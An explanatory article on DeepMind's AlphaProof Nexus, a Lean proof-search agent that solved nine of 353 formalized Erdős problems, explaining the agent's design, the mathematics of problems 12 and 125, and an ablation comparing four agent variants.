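# Why AlphaProof Nexus solved only 9 of 353 open Erdős problems

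## The problems, the agent and the result

AlphaProof Nexus is an AI system that searches for mathematical proofs and writes them in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of an argument. Google DeepMind presented the system in May 2026, together with the results of a trial on 353 open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The system solved nine of them, including two that dated from 1970, and found no proof for the other 344. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the search, gives the proofs and reports briefly on the failures.

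### Erdős problems and their catalogue

Erdős (1913–1996) wrote about 1,500 papers. For most of his life he held no permanent post and travelled from one collaborator to the next, posing problems as he went and offering cash prizes for some of them. Most of the problems belong to number theory or to combinatorics, the study of discrete arrangements such as colourings, networks and sets of integers. A student can often understand one of these problems without knowing how to start a proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on erdosproblems.com, where each has a number, a short history and a discussion thread. The site lists more than 1,200 problems, and mathematicians now cite them by Bloom's numbers.

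The entries range from minor curiosities to central open questions of their fields, as Scientific American reported. An entry may also be listed as open only because nobody has connected it with the paper that answers it. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, told the magazine that a number of the problems had looked too approachable to him, and that with enough searching he would eventually find a published solution. So "open" on the site means that Bloom and his contributors know of no answer, and a proof of an open entry can be anything from a real advance to a rediscovery. The collection has still become a showcase, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) credits it with the greatest mathematical successes of AI up to that August.

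A system that writes Lean proofs needs a formal statement of the conjecture, written in Lean rather than English. Google DeepMind maintains an open-source repository of these statements, Formal Conjectures, to which outsiders also contribute. One Erdős problem may have several formal statements there, for its parts and variants. The 353 "problems" that Tsoukalas and colleagues counted are formal statements, and the nine that the agent proved fall under only seven of Bloom's problem numbers.

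### Lean, Mathlib and sorry

A Lean file states a theorem and then builds the proof out of tactics, short commands that each carry out an elementary step. After every tactic the compiler lists the goals that remain. The proof is complete when the list is empty. Authors rarely work from bare axioms, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, supplies definitions and proved theorems for much of standard mathematics. And an author who does not yet know how to prove a step can write `sorry`, a placeholder that closes the current goal without proving it:

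```lean
theorem twice_is_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  use n
  sorry
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is some k with n + n = 2k. The tactic `use n` sets k = n, which leaves a single goal, n + n = 2n. The placeholder `sorry` on the third line closes that goal without proving it, and the file still compiles. Replacing `sorry` with `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, completes the proof.

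A proof sketch is a file that compiles but may still contain `sorry`. Sketches let a person or a program settle the outline of a long argument and then fill the gaps one at a time. But a sketch can also leave the whole difficulty of a problem in a single `sorry` and still compile.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches the problem Erdős intended. If the two differ, which is called a misformalization, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Experts on the DeepMind team therefore compared the Lean statement with the original question after each success.

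### Densities and sumsets

Several of the nine statements concern the density of infinite sets of integers. The natural density of a set A is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the integers 1, 2, …, N that belong to A, if that limit exists. For the even numbers it is 1/2. Many sets have no natural density. One example is the set of positive integers that begin with the digit 1. There are 1,111 of them up to 1,999, a share of about 5/9. There are no more up to 9,999, so the share falls to 1/9. It rises back to about 5/9 by 19,999 and keeps oscillating as N grows, so it has no limit.

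For such sets mathematicians use two substitutes that always exist:

- upper density of A = lim sup of |A ∩ [1, N]| / N as N → ∞ (5/9 in the example)
- lower density of A = lim inf of |A ∩ [1, N]| / N as N → ∞ (1/9 in the example)

A set with positive upper density contains at least some fixed positive share of the integers up to N for infinitely many N. Positive lower density is stronger because the set must do so for every sufficiently large N. When Erdős wrote "density" without an adjective, whoever translated the problem into Lean had to guess which kind he meant, and the guess mattered for two of the nine statements.

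Sets of density zero can still differ greatly in size. There are about √N perfect squares and about N/ln N primes up to N, so both sets have density zero. Problem 12 asks how fast the number of elements up to N in a certain set can grow, compared with √N and with powers of N close to N itself.

The sumset A + B consists of all sums of one element of A and one of B. If A = {1, 2, 5}, then A + A is {2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 10}. A is a Sidon set because its six possible pairs give six different sums. The number 10 is an isolated element of the sumset because neither 9 nor 11 belongs to it. Sparse sets can have a dense sumset. About √N of the integers up to N use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4, and roughly as many are doubles of such integers, yet every non-negative integer is a sum of one element from each set. A set A is a basis of order 2 if A + A contains every natural number, though some authors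 first add 0 to A or allow finitely many exceptions.

### The protocol of the run

Tsoukalas and colleagues used every Lean statement of an Erdős problem that was in Formal Conjectures in early February 2026, though they concede that the repository itself is biased towards problems that are easy to state in Lean. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* credits one of the co-authors, Gergely Bérczi, with identifying suitable problems for the system. He must have done this for the project's other applications, such as those in algebraic geometry, because the team took the whole Erdős list from the repository. Hand-picking promising problems would have raised the success rate but made it much less informative.

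DeepMind used its full-featured agent, which combines a large language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an older theorem prover and an evolutionary search. The agent worked on each problem until it found a proof or had run 3,000 episodes. An episode is one session in which the language model edits a proof sketch over many turns. Each episode is limited to 90 edits, so the agent could make up to 270,000 edits on a single problem. If all 344 unsuccessful attempts ran to their limit, they used a little over a million episodes in total.

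### How a search proceeds

The agent receives a Lean file that contains the formal statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof. It can add definitions, helper lemmas and proof steps in marked regions, but it cannot change the statement. Where Erdős asked a yes-or-no question, the file also leaves the answer blank, and the agent has to fill in true or false before it can prove anything.

This file becomes the first entry in a database of sketches, which grows during the search. Typically, ten copies of the prover work in parallel, each repeating the same cycle. First the controller, an ordinary program that directs the search, draws one sketch from the database as a starting point and two more as inspiration. It builds a prompt from the problem, the chosen sketch with its plan in English, and notes on how the older theorem prover did on the subgoals of the other two sketches. It also adds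 an instruction at random, such as to combine earlier ideas or to try a completely new approach.

During the episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons through the mathematics in text and edits the file with search-and-replace commands. Lean compiles the file after every change and returns any error messages to the model to guide the next change.

The model can also submit open subgoals to AlphaProof, the older prover, up to five times in an episode. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, trained AlphaProof to find Lean proofs by trial and reward. It returns a proof of the subgoal, a disproof, or a report of failure. A proof goes straight into the sketch. A disproof exposes a false step in the plan before further work depends on it. To save computing power, DeepMind ran AlphaProof only as a tree search, typically with 400 simulations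 per subgoal, and left out the more compute-intensive mode in which it first trains on variants of the problem.

Tsoukalas and colleagues use problem 125 to illustrate how the language model and AlphaProof work together. AlphaProof proved three of four subgoals in ten minutes but failed on the last, which contained the main idea. The language model judged that subgoal too monolithic and broke it into smaller lemmas. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes.

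At the end of an episode, a program checks that the original statement is unchanged. The system looks up the subgoal at each remaining `sorry`, which marks a gap in the proof, in a cache of subgoals settled in earlier sketches and sends the new ones to AlphaProof. If no gaps remain, a separate tool, SafeVerify, compares the proof with the original statement and rejects it if it relies on a forbidden axiom. A sketch that still has gaps goes into the database for later episodes to use.

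DeepMind also built a basic agent without the database, the ratings or AlphaProof. Its copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently, each revising its own last sketch using the compiler's feedback. In a later comparison, the basic agent also proved all nine statements, but at a higher cost on the harder ones.

### Scoring unfinished proofs

An evolutionary search keeps its better candidates and builds on them, so it needs a way to score them. AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system from which this part of the design comes, improves computer programs against a numerical target. Lean only checks whether a proof passes, so every sketch in the database that still has a gap gets the same failing result. Counting the gaps would not help much, because a single gap may contain the entire problem and be harder to close than ten routine ones.

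DeepMind instead uses copies of a second, cheaper language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which receive seven sketches at a time and rank them from best to worst. Their instructions put the robustness of the overall strategy first, the quality of the gaps second and logical correctness third. A sketch may leave routine technical steps unproved for now, but it should rank low if it leaves its central insight under a `sorry`. A sketch with no gaps should also rank low if its strategy does not lead towards a proof.

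A statistical model turns the rankings into numbers. It assigns each sketch a strength λ and assumes that a sketch comes first in its group with probability λ divided by the sum of all the strengths in the group. The same rule, applied to those left over, governs second place, third place and so on. From all the rankings so far the system estimates each λ and converts it to the scale of the Elo ratings familiar from chess:

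Elo = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀ λ

A sketch with a 400-point lead therefore has ten times the strength of the other and a 10 in 11 chance of ranking above it. Tsoukalas and colleagues print a sample prompt in which three earlier attempts have ratings between 1480 and 1520. A 40-point lead gives the stronger sketch only about a 56% chance of ranking above the other.

Ratings alone would send every episode back to the current leader. The controller therefore takes the 64 sketches with the highest ratings, rescales those ratings to a number q between 0 and 1, and adds a bonus for neglect:

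score = q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

Here v is the number of times the controller has already drawn the sketch, and V is the total for all 64 sketches. Suppose V is 400. A leading sketch with q = 0.9 and 19 earlier draws scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. A mediocre sketch with q = 0.3 and three earlier draws scores 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, so it ranks higher. After seven draws in total, the mediocre sketch's score falls to 0.8, and the leading sketch ranks higher again. Sketches that look weak therefore get a few tries each, provided they make the top 64.

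The raters only guide the search. They cannot let a false proof through, because a proof must pass Lean and SafeVerify to count as finished. But a rating is a language model's estimate of how promising a sketch is, which may have little to do with how close the sketch is to a proof, and bad ratings can waste many of the 3,000 episodes.

### Nine statements out of 353

AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 formal statements, or 2.5 percent. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares this with an earlier estimate by the mathematician Terence Tao that AI succeeds on one to two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. The figures are close, but Tao was describing AI tools in general, while DeepMind's figure comes from one system with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget.

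The table lists the nine results, with the year that Tsoukalas and colleagues assign to each question. The van der Waerden number W(k), in the fourth row, is the smallest N such that every colouring of 1, 2, …, N in two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour.

| Statement | Year | What the agent proved |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | An infinite set in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones can have at least a constant times √N members up to every large N. |
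| 12(ii) | 1970 | Such a set can even have N^(1−ε) members up to N, for every ε > 0 and all large N. |
| 125 | 1996 | Add the integers with only digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to those with only digits 0 and 1 in base 4: the sumset has lower density zero. |
| 138 (variant) | 1981 | The difference W(k+1) − W(k) tends to infinity. |
| 152 | 1994 | The sumset of a large Sidon set with itself has many isolated elements. |
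| 741(i) | 1994 | If A + A has positive upper density, A splits into two parts whose own sumsets both have positive upper density. |
| 741(ii) | 1994 | Some basis of order 2 has no split into two parts whose sumsets both have bounded gaps. |
| 846 | 1992 | Some infinite set of points in the plane is no finite union of sets without three points on a line, although half of any n of its points can avoid such triples. |
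| 26 (variant) | 1995 | Some sequence whose reciprocals sum to infinity has this property: after a shift by any k ≥ 1, the multiples of its terms have upper density below 3/4. |

All nine solved problems belong to number theory or combinatorics. They vary widely in weight. Problem 12 had drawn several papers with partial results before 2026, while the agent's argument for the variant of problem 138 takes two short paragraphs in English. Not all nine results fully answer a numbered problem. The agent solved only variants of problems 138 and 26, and problem 12 has a third part that remains open.

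### From preprint to *Science*

Tsoukalas and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on 21 May 2026, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October with the same main results. Zhang (张, 2026) covered the journal article for China's Science and Technology Daily in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级别数学问题*. Zhang repeats the preprint's figure of nine problems solved out of 353 and its finding that the basic agent could prove the same nine. In the same issue, *Science* ran a commentary whose message, according to Zhang, was that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived.

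Tsoukalas and colleagues are more reserved, writing that most Erdős problems remain out of reach for their agents, let alone problems that need extensive new theory. In October, Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, assessed the work in Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), *KI in der Mathematik*, a set of expert comments from Science Media Center Germany. He noted that the fields were not his own and that he was giving his impression of how mathematicians had reacted. He said some of the solutions were real progress on small questions that researchers had tried and failed to answer. Others were partial, or ran parallel to existing literature that nobody had recognised as a route to a proof. He called the work an interesting data point for May but considered it much less relevant by October, given the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic had published in the meantime. He praised DeepMind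 for releasing every proof in Lean alongside readable versions. However, outsiders cannot run the system, so they cannot repeat the 353 searches. Schmitt is close to the subject, since he leads a project at ETH in which Bérczi helped to develop another AI system for mathematics.

### Five possible explanations

Difficulty can explain why the agent solved nine problems and failed on 344 only if it is measured independently of those results, for example by the record of mathematicians' earlier attempts or their estimates from before the run. Otherwise the explanation is nearly circular, because people tend to call a problem easy once a machine has solved it.

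A problem can stay open for thirty years because it is too hard for everyone who tries it, or because it is obscure and no one has spent much time on it. Schmitt's remarks give some support to both explanations, since he mentions researchers who had tried some of the problems and existing papers that came close to answering others.

About 850 entries in Bloom's catalogue cannot have had a formal Lean statement in the run, but all 353 problems did, so the lack of a statement cannot explain why the agent solved nine and failed on the other 344. The proofs required could explain the difference. One proof may need only primes, remainders and counting, all of which Mathlib covers well, while another rests on theory that nobody has yet written in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues connect their successes with areas where Mathlib is mature and where problems break up into manageable subgoals.

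The agent may also have failed on some of the 344 unsolved problems because it was unlucky or stopped too soon. The limit of 3,000 episodes is arbitrary, and the agent's searches vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. If this explanation is right, the unfinished sketches should look like proofs in progress, with gaps that a longer search could plausibly have closed.

The last possible explanation is the language model. In DeepMind's tests, the basic agent proved all nine problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of them with smaller Gemini models. If the model is the main limit, the result reflects what one model could do in early 2026, and stronger models should be able to solve more of the remaining 344 problems without changes to the rest of the agent.

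## Problem 12: two questions answered, a third left open

Problem 12 asks three questions about the same kind of set. All three come from one paper, and their Lean statements are in one file. AlphaProof Nexus answered two of the questions but not the third, and nothing the three have in common can explain that difference.

### Property P

In *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers* (1970), Erdős and Sárközy first asked how large a set of positive integers can be if no element divides the sum of two others. They reduced this to an older question, the size of sets without three equally spaced elements. They then weakened the condition, requiring only that no element divide the sum of two larger elements, and called this property P. The set {3, 4, 5} lacks this property because 3 divides 4 + 5, while {7, 8, 9} has it because 7 does not divide 8 + 9.

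The set {7, 8, 9} is the top third of the integers from 1 to 9, and the top third of the integers from 1 to n always has property P. Suppose a is greater than 2n/3, and b and c are larger than a but at most n. Then b + c is greater than 2a and less than 3a, so it cannot be a multiple of a. Erdős believed that no set with property P has noticeably more than n/3 elements. He repeated the question in about ten papers up to 1996 and eventually offered $100 for an answer. Bedert (2023), in *On a problem of Erdős and Sárközy*, confirmed his belief by proving that for large n the maximum is exactly n/3, rounded up. The best previous bound, n/2, is nearly trivial.

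Problem 12 concerns infinite sets. Erdős and Sárközy proved that an infinite set with property P has density zero, which leaves a wide range of possible sizes. The three parts of the problem ask where in that range such sets can lie:

- (i) Can such a set have at least a constant times √N members up to N, for every large N?
- (ii) Is there a constant c > 0 such that every such set has fewer than N^(1−c) members up to N, for infinitely many N?
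- (iii) Do the reciprocals of the members always have a finite sum?

Erdős and Sárközy guessed that the answer to both (ii) and (iii) was yes. They pointed to a similar kind of set, in which no element is a sum of distinct other elements. Such sets satisfy both statements, and the reciprocals of their elements add up to less than 103.

### Decades of work on squares

The 1970 paper also gives an infinite example, the squares of the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (9, 49, 121, 361, ...). If such a prime p divides q² + r², it must divide both q and r. When q and r are other primes, p divides neither, so p² cannot divide q² + r². This set has roughly √N / log N members up to N, a factor of log N below the size part (i) requires.

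Erdős asked several times for something better. The first substantial improvement came from Elsholtz and Planitzer (2016), in *On Erdős and Sárközy's sequences with Property P*. They squared products of several such primes instead of single primes, and let the number of primes grow with N. To stop an element with few prime factors from dividing a sum of elements with many, they multiplied each square by an extra factor that marks how many primes went into it. Their set has at least a constant times

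√N / ( √(log N) · (log log N)² · (log log log N)² )

members up to N. This is much closer to √N, but still short of it. Any set made of squares has at most √N members up to N, so the approach could never have settled part (ii).

Two other results give upper bounds on the size of such sets, but only when no two elements share a prime factor. Elsholtz and Planitzer credit Tomasz Schoen with the bound 2N^(2/3) and Stephan Baier with improving it by a factor of about log N. A set with close to N members must therefore contain many elements that share prime factors, unlike the set of squares of primes.

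Problem 12 was not especially obscure, though specialists had given it only limited attention. Erdős had advertised it, at least three papers had addressed the infinite version, and Bedert had solved the finite one.

### The proof of part (i)

The agent builds its set out of blocks. Each block lies in an interval from N to 1.1N, and a long gap separates it from the next. The proof that the set has property P has to rule out two cases: a, b and c all lie in one block, or at least one of b and c lies in a later block than a.

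The agent uses remainders to exclude the second case. It assigns each block its own odd prime. Every element of a block is a multiple of the block's own prime and leaves remainder 1 on division by the prime of each earlier block. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that integers with all these remainders exist. For moduli without common factors, it states that every combination of remainders belongs to exactly one residue class modulo their product. The first four blocks look like this:

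| Block | Own prime | Product V of primes so far | Elements leave this remainder modulo V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 105 | 91 |
| 4 | 11 | 1,155 | 946 |

For example, 91 is a multiple of 7 and leaves remainder 1 on division by both 3 and 5. Let a lie in block 1 and b in a later block. Then b leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and c leaves remainder 0 if it lies in block 1 or 1 if it lies in a later block, so b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2. Since a is a multiple of 3, it cannot divide b + c. The same argument works for every other block and its prime.

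Within a single block, b + c lies between 2P and 2.2P, while a lies between P and 1.1P. The only multiple of a that b + c could equal is 2a, which would put a exactly halfway between b and c. The agent prevents this by choosing elements of which no three are equally spaced, and it gets them from a trick with digits. Write a number in base 2 and read the same digits in base 3. The numbers 0 to 7 then become

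0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13.

These are the integers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. Twice such a number has only the digits 0 and 2. The sum of two different ones has a 1 wherever their digits differ, so it cannot be twice a third, and no three are equally spaced. For example, 4 and 10 are 011 and 101 in base 3. Their sum is 14, or 112, and half of that is 7, which is not on the list. Each element of a block has the form P + V·f, where f comes from this list and P has the remainder that the block needs. Multiplying f by V and adding P keeps that remainder and leaves no three elements equally spaced.

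The remaining step is to count the set's members up to N. The set gains no members in the gap between blocks while N keeps growing, so each block needs enough elements to keep the count at about √N or more until the next block starts. The agent therefore gives each block about √P′ elements, where P′ is the start of the following block. This is enough throughout the gap, where N is less than P′. If N lies inside a block starting at P, the previous block supplies about √P elements, and N is at most 1.1P, so the total is at least a constant times √N.

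The blocks can hold this many elements because the digit trick gives 2^k numbers below 3^k. The agent uses k = (i + 20)³ for block i. The next block starts at roughly 3^((i+21)³), and the square root of that is about 1.73^((i+21)³), which is smaller than 2^((i+20)³). The added 20 makes this inequality hold from the first block on, but it also makes the numbers so large that the smallest element of the set has more than 3,800 digits.

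### What changes in part (ii)

The digit trick keeps too few integers for part (ii). It keeps only about M^0.63 of the integers up to M (log 2 / log 3 is about 0.63), so the blocks could not contain, say, N^0.9 members in total. The agent replaces it with a denser set that has no three equally spaced members, based on a construction by Felix Behrend.

Each list of digits between 1 and m can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per digit. The construction keeps only the points at one distance from the origin, chosen so that many points remain. Such a distance always exists because there are few possible distances. The remaining points lie on a sphere, and the midpoint of any two lies inside it, so no point in the set is the midpoint of two others. Each list is then read as a number in base 2m + 1. Adding two of these numbers never causes a carry, so no number in the set is the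 average of two others. This leaves about M^(log m / log(2m+1)) numbers up to M. The exponent approaches 1 as m grows, and is about 0.91 for m = 1,000.

The primes and remainders work as before. For every ε > 0, the agent picks a suitable m and obtains a set with at least N^(1−ε) members up to N, for every large N. No constant c can therefore satisfy part (ii), so the answer is no, and the 1970 guess was wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues state the theorem as if a single set works for every ε, but their proof gives a different set for each ε, because m depends on ε. This is enough to answer the question, which is only whether some c works for all sets.

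Part (i) follows from part (ii), because with ε = 1/4 the set has at least N^(3/4) members up to N, which is more than √N. The agent proved both parts separately only because Formal Conjectures lists them as separate theorems, so two of the nine successes amount to one mathematical result.

### A simpler proof from the 1970 paper

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that a minor adjustment to a construction in the original paper would have answered both questions, which emerged after DeepMind had made the proofs public. They do not describe the adjustment, but it is not hard to find one that works.

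Erdős and Sárközy had also used blocks, to show that a set with property P can come as close as one likes to positive density at certain values of N. They chose numbers y₁ < y₂ < … that grow very fast. Block i of their set consists of all integers between y_i and 1.5·y_i that leave remainder 1 on division by (2y_{i−1})!, the product of all integers up to 2y_{i−1}. This factorial is a multiple of every element of every earlier block, so later elements leave remainder 1 on division by each earlier one. But each block has to start beyond the factorial, so just before it starts the set has fewer than log N members, which is far too few for part (i).

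The factorial is much larger than necessary because it protects against every earlier element individually, when one prime for each earlier block is enough. With primes instead, block i can consist of all integers between 2^(i³) and 1.1·2^(i³) that have the remainders described above. The product of the primes is less than 2^((i+2)²), so the block has 2^(i³) members, up to a factor whose exponent grows only like i². The next block starts at 2^((i+1)³), whose exponent is only about 3i² larger than i³, so the ratio of the two exponents tends to 1. This set therefore has at least N^(1−ε) members up to N for every ε > 0 and all large N, which settles both (i) and (ii).

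This version omits the digit trick and the sphere, which were never necessary because Property P concerns only sums of two *larger* elements. If b and c are both larger than a, then b + c is larger than 2a, so the equation b + c = 2a, which the agent took care to exclude, can't hold. The size argument for {7, 8, 9} already covers everything inside a block. Sets without equal spacing matter for the question that Erdős and Sárközy considered first and dropped, where no element may divide the sum of any two others.

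Lean rejects invalid steps but not superfluous ones, so the agent's proofs are correct despite the detour. The simpler proof does make the result look easier, though. Parts (i) and (ii) stayed open for 56 years even though the block idea was in the original paper and the Chinese Remainder Theorem is textbook material. The published attempts to enlarge the infinite example had improved the squares instead. The solution needed a change of approach rather than a powerful technique, and a system that can try many approaches and check each one is well placed to find it. The agent found several proofs of part (ii).

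### Why part (iii) is different

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues described part (iii) as still open and apparently difficult. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12*, the documentation for the Lean file, lists all three parts with their answers still blank. Since the team tried every statement in the repository, part (iii) was almost certainly among the 344 failures.

Part (iii) is no harder to state in Lean than parts (i) and (ii), since all three use the same definition of a permitted set and part (iii) adds only Mathlib's standard notion of a summable series. It is also no more obscure, since it is listed beside the other two. The agent used the same model and the same limit of 3,000 episodes for each part. The unknown proof of part (iii) may still need theory that Mathlib lacks, or a longer search might have found it. But the mathematics suggests a more direct reason for the failure,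 that the idea behind the solved parts does not work for part (iii).

To refute the 1970 guess in part (iii), a set with property P would need reciprocals with an infinite sum. Having more than N^(1−ε) members up to N for every ε > 0 is not enough. A set with about N/(log N)² members meets that condition, but its reciprocals have a finite sum. The primes, with about N/log N members, are just dense enough for the sum to be infinite. A counterexample would have to be roughly as dense as the primes over a very long range.

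The block construction does not come close. In the proof of part (i), the reciprocals in a block add up to less than 1/(10V), where V is the product of primes in the table above. Since V runs through 3, 15, 105, 1,155 and so on, the total for the whole set is below 0.05. Filling the blocks completely, as in the simpler proof, hardly helps. Moving them closer together doesn't help, because a block that starts a thousand times earlier has about a thousandth as many members, each a thousandth of the size, so its reciprocals have about the same sum.

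Allowing later elements more remainders would still leave the sum of the reciprocals finite, as long as the blocks are long compared with the product of the primes. The agent allows later elements only the remainder 1 on division by an earlier block's prime p, but the argument works whenever no two later elements have remainders adding up to 0 or p. Later elements could therefore use one remainder from each pair, such as 1 and p − 1 or 2 and p − 2, but not 0. That allows (p − 1)/2 of the p remainders, slightly less than half. Every earlier block imposes such a restriction with its own prime, so fewer than one integer in a thousand is still available after ten blocks, and fewer than one in a million after twenty. If the blocks are long enough, their reciprocals therefore shrink at least as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8.

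The same repeated halving is central to the 1970 proof that a set with property P has density zero. Erdős and Sárközy found many elements that, after division by a common factor, shared no factors with one another. Each excluded about half of the remaining possibilities for larger elements. This may make their guess about part (iii) plausible, but it doesn't prove it. Their fast-growing example shows that a set with property P can be almost as dense as one likes at isolated values of N, so no useful bound on the number of members can hold at every N. A proof that the reciprocals always have a finite sum would have to show that such dense stretches are rare in every set with property P. For parts (i) and (ii), the agent only had to construct examples.

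## Problem 125: the hardest proof and the price of searching

Problem 125 asks how dense one particular set is, whereas in problem 12 the agent could choose its own set. When DeepMind later compared four versions of its agent on the nine solved statements, three of them had their lowest success rate on problem 125. That comparison is also the main evidence on what the searches cost and how much the nine successes depended on luck.

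### Adding powers of 3 to powers of 4

Let A be the set of integers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which the agent also used for problem 12(i), and let B be the set of integers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, ...). The elements of A are the sums of distinct powers of 3, and the elements of B are the sums of distinct powers of 4. Hasler and Melfi (2024), in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*, trace the problem to a 1996 paper in which Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked whether A + B has positive density. Erdős conjectured that it does. The Lean statement counted among the nine solved problems is about lower density, whereas an earlier version left the kind of density ambiguous.

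A rough count supports Erdős. Up to N, the set A has about N^0.63 elements and B has about N^0.5, so there are about N^1.13 pairs for only N integers. If the sums were distributed at random, they would include almost every integer. Small cases also support him, since only four integers up to 206 (62, 63, 143 and 144) are missing from A + B.

Then comes a long gap. The next power of 3 is 243 and the next power of 4 is 256. Without them, the largest possible sum is

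(1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) + (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 121 + 85 = 206,

so all 36 integers from 207 to 242 are missing. The same thing happens wherever a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. The powers of 3 below 3^k add up to about half of 3^k, and the powers of 4 below 4^m add up to about a third of 4^m. If 3^k and 4^m are nearly equal, the smaller powers together reach only five sixths of the way to them, and the last sixth stays empty.

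### Why the lower density is zero

One gap of this kind is not enough to answer the question, because the sums could become dense again afterwards. The agent's proof shows that the gap repeats inside a much longer interval, and then that this pattern repeats at larger and larger scales.

Let D(N) be the share of the integers from 0 to N − 1 that belong to A + B. Choose k and m so that 3^k and 4^m are close, and call the smaller of the two M. Suppose M = 3^k (the other case works the same way). Now split every element at this height, with a = 3^k·a′ + a″ and b = 4^m·b′ + b″, where a″ and b″ contain the low digits. Then

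a + b = M·(a′ + b′) + (4^m − M)·b′ + a″ + b″.

Removing the low digits of a leaves a number that still has only the digits 0 and 1, so a′ belongs to A. In the same way b′ belongs to B, and y = a′ + b′ is itself an element of A + B. If a + b is less than M·N, then y is less than N, which leaves at most N·D(N) possible values of y. Everything after M·y in the formula is a remainder between 0 and

C = (4^m − M)·N + (3^k − 1)/2 + (4^m − 1)/3.

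The value of y and the remainder together determine the sum, so there are at most N·D(N)·(C + 1) sums below M·N. Dividing by M·N gives

D(M·N) ≤ D(N) · (C + 1)/M.

If the two powers were exactly equal, the factor (C + 1)/M would be about 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. A relative difference of d between them adds roughly d·N to that factor. The share therefore falls by a fixed factor as long as d is much smaller than 1/N.

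The powers 243 and 256 are too far apart to be of much use. They differ by about 5 percent, and the factor is below 1 only for N = 1 and N = 2. The powers 3^53 and 4^42 are a much better pair. Both are about 1.94 × 10^25, and they differ by only 0.21 percent, which keeps the factor below 0.99 for every N up to 74.

Closer pairs always exist because the ratio of log 4 to log 3 is irrational, which follows from the fact that powers of 3 are odd and powers of 4 are even, so the two never coincide beyond 1. By Dirichlet's approximation theorem, there are then arbitrarily large k and m for which 4^m/3^k is as close to 1 as the proof requires. So for any starting N there is a larger N₁ = M·N with D(N₁) ≤ 0.99·D(N). Repeating this step r times, each time starting from the new value, brings the share down to at most 0.99^r. The share therefore comes arbitrarily close to zero at some very large values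 of N, so the lower density is zero.

These values of N grow very fast. After one round with N = 74 and the pair above, the new starting point is about 1.4 × 10^27, and the next two powers must agree to about one part in 10^28, which typically requires exponents around 10^28. Counting sums on a computer would therefore have given little hint of the answer.

### One step short in 2024

Hasler and Melfi had already taken the main step of this proof. They showed that the lower density is at most 1015/1458, or about 0.696, by choosing a power of 3 and a power of 4 very close together and looking at the sums up to 243 times their size. In the notation above, this is one round starting from N = 243. Of the integers from 0 to 242, 203 are sums, and 203/243 × 5/6 = 1015/1458. They stopped after this round, but a second from the new starting point would have given 0.58, a third 0.48, and so on down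 to zero.

Their main theorem goes in the opposite direction, giving a lower bound of a constant times N^0.97777 on the number of elements of A + B up to N. This improved on the exponent of 0.965 that Melfi proved in 2001. Raising the exponent is a natural goal for anyone who expects the density to be positive, as Erdős did. Together with the new result, the theorem implies that the share of integers up to N that lie in A + B approaches zero at some scales, but no faster than about N^(−0.022).

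The agent had less reason to favour one answer, because its Lean file left the choice of true or false blank and the sample prompt that Tsoukalas and colleagues print includes one sketch for each answer. As in problem 12, the published literature contained most of the proof and lacked only a short step in a direction that specialists had not pursued. Problem 125 was still hard for the agents, perhaps because the argument has to keep track of two number bases and a chain of growing scales in Lean.

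The result leaves the upper density open. The proof controls D(N) only at specially chosen values of N, and the share of sums may rise again between them. As of May 2026, the upper density could also be zero, in which case A + B has natural density zero, or it could be positive, in which case A + B has no natural density. Either way, Erdős's conjecture is false for natural density, as is a generalisation that Hasler and Melfi had posed as an open question. The generalisation replaces 3 and 4 with several bases without common factors, where the pairs (or triples, and so on) again outnumber the integers.

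### Four agents on nine statements

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested which parts of the full-featured agent mattered. They compared it with the basic agent and two versions in between. One adds only AlphaProof to the basic agent, and the other adds only the evolutionary search with its shared database.

The two agents with evolutionary search made ten attempts at each statement, each with ten provers working together. The two without it made 100 attempts, each with a single prover. To make the numbers comparable, the team sorted these 100 attempts into groups of ten and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it produced a proof. Every experiment stopped after 48 hours. The table gives the solve rates, the share of attempts or groups that ended in a verified proof.

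| Statement | Basic | Basic + AlphaProof | Basic + evolution | Full-featured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
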